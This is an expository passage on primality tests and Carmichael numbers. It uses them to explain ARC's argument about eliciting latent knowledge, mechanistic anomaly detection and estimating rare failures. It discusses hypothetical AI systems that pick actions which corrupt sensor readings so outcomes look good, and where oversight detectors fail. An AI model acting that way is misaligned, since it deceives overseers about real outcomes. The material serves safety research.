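Crasmaru combined a network with the kind of search AlphaZero uses, but trained the network to copy moves from solutions that a program had worked out from the known factors, rather than by self-play. The network also received the number of ones in each factor's binary form. With prime factors of 16 binary digits, the best version chose the right next move 95 per cent of the time, but on its own it finished only about 5 per cent of games. This is the expected rate for games of about 60 moves, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05.

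The hard part was choosing what to aim for. In a test with 12-digit factors, a network that also received the final distribution of tokens among the diagonals solved every game, while a similar network without this information solved none.

The program did better with search, solving 49 of 50 games with 8-bit factors, four of five with 12-bit factors and two of five with 16-bit factors. It used 20,000 simulations per move for the two larger sizes. But only 3,030 primes have exactly 16 bits, so an ordinary program could solve any of the largest games with at most 3,030 divisions.

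Crasmaru expected the method to fail on larger boards, because success would amount to a new fast method for factoring. Failure at the factoring game is therefore weaker evidence about the limits of learning than failure at Nim, which a few lines of code can play perfectly. Testing for primes is more like Nim, since fast methods exist and the question is whether training finds one.

### Concepts in chess and Go

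A controller can learn to make many distinctions when the reward favours them, as AlphaZero did in chess. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that they could use simple probes to read many human chess concepts from its activations, such as material balance and king safety. AlphaZero had not trained on human games, and many of these concepts became easier to read during training.

Concepts such as material in chess help predict who will win, and partial information is often enough to estimate them. Someone who can't see one corner of a chessboard can usually still tell which side has more pieces. Even a rough estimate of material improves play, so training can refine it gradually. In Nim, by contrast, a nim-sum with one wrong digit leads to the wrong move.

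Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already have. They looked in its activations for patterns associated with its choice of plans, and kept those that were rare in human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four did better on new positions afterwards. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice.

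A program can play very well and still misjudge unusual positions. Go programs that play far better than any human have judged circular groups of stones safe when the opponent was about to capture them. Whether such a group is safe can depend on stones all the way round the circle. Large circular groups are also rare in ordinary games, including those a program plays against itself, so its reward seldom depended on judging them correctly.

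## When a cheaper test stands in for the concept

Go programs could misjudge large circular groups because they rarely encountered them. A system that classifies numbers could similarly perform well by learning a fast test, such as the Fermat test, that agrees with primality on almost every number. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has used the numbers that the Fermat test misclassifies to argue that a learned system may be unable to distinguish two kinds of case that people need to tell apart.

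### The Fermat test and its exceptions

The calculation with powers of 2 that showed 7,921 to be composite was one round of this test. Each round picks a random whole number a below n, called the base, and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. If n is prime, they always do.

Most composites fail for most bases. The composite 7,921 passes for only 89 of the 7,921 bases from 0 to 7,920. The composite 341 passes with base 2 but fails with base 3, because 3³⁴¹ leaves a remainder of 168 instead of 3 when divided by 341.

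A few composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every base. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Fermat's little theorem explains why. If p is prime and does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

So a⁵⁶⁰ is a power of a², of a¹⁰ and of a¹⁶. It leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of the three primes that does not divide a, so a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If the prime does divide a, both a and a⁵⁶¹ leave remainder 0. The primes 3, 11 and 17 therefore all divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, and so does their product, 561.

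The same reasoning covers any n that has no repeated prime factor, as long as p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. A prime meets both conditions because its only prime factor is itself. Divisibility alone is not enough, since 7,921, which is 89 × 89, fails the test even though 88 divides 7,920.

There are only 43 Carmichael numbers below one million, so a system that ran the Fermat test with every base would classify 99.996 per cent of the numbers in that range correctly, far more than any of the rules based on small divisors. A random sample of 2,000 of these numbers would have a more than 90 per cent chance of including none of the system's mistakes.

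### How Miller–Rabin catches 561

The Miller–Rabin test's extra check on the last few squarings relies on a fact about square roots. If x² leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, then n divides x² − 1, which is (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime n must divide one of the two brackets, so x must leave remainder 1 or n − 1. If n is composite, some of its factors can divide one bracket and the rest the other, so x can leave a different remainder.

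Since 560 is 16 × 35, the test with base 2 starts from 2³⁵ and squares four times.

| Power | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561. But 67 is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 561, so 561 must be composite. Its factors can be found in the product (67 − 1)(67 + 1) = 66 × 68, since 66 is a multiple of 3 and 11, and 68 is a multiple of 17.

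Miller–Rabin also makes mistakes with base 2 alone, first at 2,047 (23 × 89). But no odd composite passes for more than a quarter of the possible bases, so there is no counterpart to the Carmichael numbers. The chance that a given odd composite passes with twenty random bases is less than one in a trillion.

### What a search does to rare errors

An error rate measured on random numbers can be badly wrong for numbers that someone has chosen. A system that uses only the Fermat test with base 2 accepts 245 odd composites below one million, about one in 320 of the odd numbers it accepts. But if someone uses it to look for Mersenne primes and tries 2ᵖ − 1 for each of the 25 primes p below 100, all 25 numbers pass, and 15 are composite.

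2ᵖ is exactly n + 1, so it leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Since p also divides n − 1, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 too, whether or not n is prime. With the same test as before, 60 per cent of the numbers it accepts are now not prime, up from 0.3 per cent.

Another base can help in this case. Base 3, for example, rejects 2,047. But no extra base will reject a Carmichael number. Suppose a search goes up through the sums of two different positive cubes and stops at the first that passes for every base. None of these sums is prime, because a³ + b³ = (a + b)(a² − ab + b²) and both factors are greater than 1. The search stops at 1,729, which is 12³ + 1³ and also 7 × 13 × 19, a Carmichael number. Any later sum that passed would also be a Carmichael number.

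Most properties are less extreme. If Carmichael numbers make up a share ε of the accepted numbers, and a property holds for a share c of them and a share q of the primes, then the share of composites among the search results is

εc / (εc + (1 − ε)q)

Below one million, ε is about 0.00055. If half the Carmichael numbers had the property but only one prime in 10,000 did, about 73 per cent of the results would be composite.

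### Christiano's argument

Christiano built on this effect in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (late 2022). He considered a system that predicts what sensors will show after a given action, and a second process that searches for actions whose predicted readings look good. Some actions will look good because the outcome is good, and others because the readings no longer reflect what is happening. He asked whether the predictor has to contain anything that distinguishes these two cases.

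His comparison with primes runs as follows:

1. People see the Fermat test pass for many random numbers and form the concept "prime" to explain it.
2. Training produces a predictor that contains the Fermat test and nothing stronger.
3. The predictor treats primes and Carmichael numbers alike, so it has no answer to give when someone asks which kind a number is.
4. People then use it to search for a prime with some further property. If the property is rare among primes and common among composites, they get a Carmichael number.

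| Numbers | Sensor readings |
|---|---|
| The Fermat test passes | The predicted pictures show smiling people |
| The number is prime | The people really are happy |
| The number is a Carmichael number | The readings are corrupted |
| A search for a pass plus a further property | A search for workable actions with good-looking predictions |

If the comparison holds, better training targets would not help. Rewarding correct answers about primality cannot teach the predictor a fast primality test if no such test exists. Inspecting the predictor's internals would not help either, because the inspector would need the same test.

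ARC hoped that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms, or ways of producing the same output, could be told apart efficiently, which would prevent this situation. Christiano put the chance at about 20 per cent that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out corrupted readings. He doubted the claim because it would cover every possible circuit. He also pointed out that a calculation can depend on a structure without revealing it. The Fermat test rejects composites without finding their factors, and a determinant can show that a full pairing of workers and jobs exists without identifying the pairs.

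### Whether the example fits

Miller–Rabin quickly tells primes from Carmichael numbers, so they are not a counterexample to ARC's claim. Christiano wrote that he had no real counterexample, which would be a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to distinguish them. He considered this only weak evidence for the claim, because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to look for a counterexample.

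A reader of the post distinguished two claims that the post sometimes treated as one. The first is that some fast algorithm can determine which mechanism is at work on a given input. The second is that some fast procedure can produce that algorithm from the trained model. The first claim holds for primes, but nobody has the procedure that the second requires. Christiano replied that the second claim can't be literally true, because someone could deliberately scramble a circuit beyond recognition. He wanted a weaker version, in which the procedure also receives a hint that is no harder to learn than the model itself.

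For primes, the hint might specify which parts of the Fermat test to vary. He thought the exact test of Agrawal and colleagues was the most likely to work this way, because it looks like the Fermat test with the base a replaced by a + X, where X is an unspecified quantity. If n is prime, the matching coefficients of (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ leave the same remainders on division by n. They do not all match for n = 561. With a = 1, the coefficient of X³ in the first expression is 29,269,240, which leaves a remainder of 187 on division by 561, but the remainder would be 0 if 561 were prime. To keep the calculation short, the test treats Xʳ as 1 for some small r.

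But Christiano knew of no automatic way to make this change, or the one that leads to Miller–Rabin. People had the Fermat test for a long time before they found, in the 1970s, a fast test without its exceptions. An automatic method would have to make that discovery without any facts about numbers, which he called a tall order.

A network that ran the Fermat test might contain information that isn't in its output. If it works through the binary digits of 561 from left to right, it calculates 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ on the way, which leave remainders of 67 and 1 when divided by 561. Miller–Rabin uses those values to reject 561, and a probe on the network's activations could in principle find them. If the network works from right to left, it calculates neither power. Whether its activations distinguish 561 from a prime therefore depends on how it carries out the test, which can't be inferred from its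 answers because both methods give the same ones.

It is also debatable whether primes and Carmichael numbers pass by different mechanisms. Both pass because n has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p of n. On this view, the system has correctly learned this shared property rather than primality. Christiano accepted in the discussion that his example might fail in this way if, in some precise sense, true and corrupted readings differ in mechanism but primes and Carmichael numbers don't.

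He also doubted the other side of the comparison, since a predictor that related to people as the Fermat test relates to primes would understand very little about what a person is. Primality has little internal structure, whereas a scene has many parts that affect one another, and a system that models those parts may have more ways to tell a real scene from a false reading. This difference seems to me the weakest point of the analogy, but the argument is only plausible, since nobody has shown that a good predictor must model a scene that way.

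### A distinction missing from the data

One reader objected that the problem is an ordinary gap in the training data. If the data include no Carmichael numbers, the system can't be expected to learn to tell them from primes. On this view, the remedy is to find some and train on them.

Christiano answered that he was not worried about things the system has no way to predict. If the predictor cannot foresee that an action will produce good-looking readings, a search has no basis for selecting that action. But the predictor correctly forecasts that Carmichael numbers will pass, so a search can try candidates until one passes without the predictor being wrong about any of them.

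The reader then said that this amounts to a truism, since a system needs something that distinguishes two cases in order to tell them apart, and cited one of the regulator theorems. Christiano replied that more is available in the case of primes. A clean set of examples can show which numbers people mean, and a suitable test exists, so the only thing missing is a way to find that test automatically.

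Training on more labelled examples may not fix the problem. A network trained on every number below one million could store the 43 Carmichael numbers in that range as exceptions and still accept 1,024,651 as prime, although it equals 19 × 199 × 271. The network has enough information to answer correctly, because a number's digits determine whether it is prime. More examples would help only if they led training to a better test, and the parity experiments showed that training can miss a simple function even when the examples determine it.

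### Passing for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022; ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") proposed a way to tell two mechanisms apart without labelled examples of the second. The method is to find an explanation for a model's predictions on trusted data, then check whether the same explanation holds for each new case.

One of its test problems uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. One sensor reads the cell at position (25, 25) and another reads the cell at (75, 75). A glider that sets off the first will set off the second 200 steps later, but two separate gliders can produce the same readings by coincidence. A network learns to predict the readings, and the problem is to tell from its internals whether it is predicting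 one glider that sets off both sensors or two that set off one each. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a similar case, in which scientists want to turn an explanation of the pattern into a glider detector.

The plan has trouble with cases that are new but genuine. Suppose the trusted data show a diamond that stays in its vault because nobody tries to steal it. If a guard later stops a thief, the diamond is still there, but not for the usual reason. ARC suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate, and looking for the earliest common cause of their readings, which in both cases is the diamond being in the vault.

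David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, was not convinced that anyone can draw this boundary. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025), he expected constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a thief brought a slightly different drill. Other researchers at ARC thought only stranger events would cause them. He added that the disagreement might not mean much, because nobody had an actual algorithm.

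Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that some existing detectors separated normal from anomalous behaviour very well on certain tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks tested.

Matolcsi also discussed an easier version, in which a slow, trusted system defines the right answer and the aim is to detect quickly when a fast system would give a different one. His example was a strong chess network and an exhaustive search of the game, and he could not imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the search. Trial division and the Fermat test are another such pair. They give the same answer for nearly every number but have no steps in common. Miller–Rabin can still quickly detect where their answers differ, without following the steps of trial division. The primality tests therefore support Matolcsi's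 doubt about matching steps, but not the conclusion that a fast check is impossible.

### From explanations to estimates

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) took up a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* describes the aim as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. The *Low probability estimation* talk published by FAR.AI describes the underlying conjecture that a method using the system's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well.

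The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this with the Liouville function, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰. Suppose we compute it for 1,000 of them and get +1 for 520 and −1 for 480. Sampling assumes the other numbers resemble these, so it estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's method starts by assuming that the signs balance and are unrelated to one another. The 1,000 known values then give no information about the rest, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the signs behave like coin flips, the true average is typically around 0.00003 in size, so the second estimate is much closer.

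Nobody has proved that the signs are unrelated. ARC holds that if they are related, there is a reason, and someone could add that reason to the method as advice.

Even an almost exact estimate of this kind doesn't show whether an individual number, such as 7,917, has the value +1 or −1. Similarly, a good estimate of how many composites pass the Fermat test would not show that 561 is one of them.

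The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method for estimating the average output of a simple network with random weights without running it. When the layers are wide, the method is more accurate than sampling. The Center compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the next step, to trained networks, to be much harder.

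Estimates could be most useful for rare failures. A sample of 10,000 random numbers below one million would contain no Carmichael numbers about 65 per cent of the time. Matolcsi noted in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) that if a sample of that size shows no failures, we can't tell whether the failure rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. He was pessimistic about estimates here too. ARC's early method for language models beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which deliberately draws rare cases more often and then corrects for this.

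Even if the estimated failure rate were correct for random inputs, a search would encounter a different rate, as the example of numbers one less than a power of 2 showed. Matolcsi described a possible answer, in which an adversary looks for whole families of inputs with a high estimated failure rate and training then pushes that rate down. He thought finding such families would be very hard.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi also made a broader criticism, that he saw no clear line between what needs explaining and what can be accepted as a brute fact about the data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and nothing inside the model needs further explanation. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also count as a brute fact, the explanation leaves out what people want to check.

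ARC replied in 2026 that everything that follows from computation alone needs an explanation, and that only facts about the data, preferably simple ones, can be taken as given. A prime classifier's inputs and labels both come from arithmetic, so its behaviour would follow from computation alone. An explanation of a trained one should therefore cover why it accepts the composite number 561.

The reply rests on ARC's no-coincidence principle, the belief that every surprising regularity in a computation has a reason. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposed a class of random networks for studying a formal version of the principle. Carmichael numbers fit the principle well. It is surprising that 561 passes for all 561 bases, and the reason is that 2, 10 and 16 divide 560.

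A machine may not be able to find a short reason even if one exists. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that good explanations very likely exist for all computations, but he thought it less than 50 per cent likely that finding them is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself. He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The earlier 20 per cent figure concerned a different question, whether a mathematical claim is true.

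He had used primes to ask whether an output looks good for the right reasons. According to the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, work on checking this is mostly on hold, and nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise conjecture.
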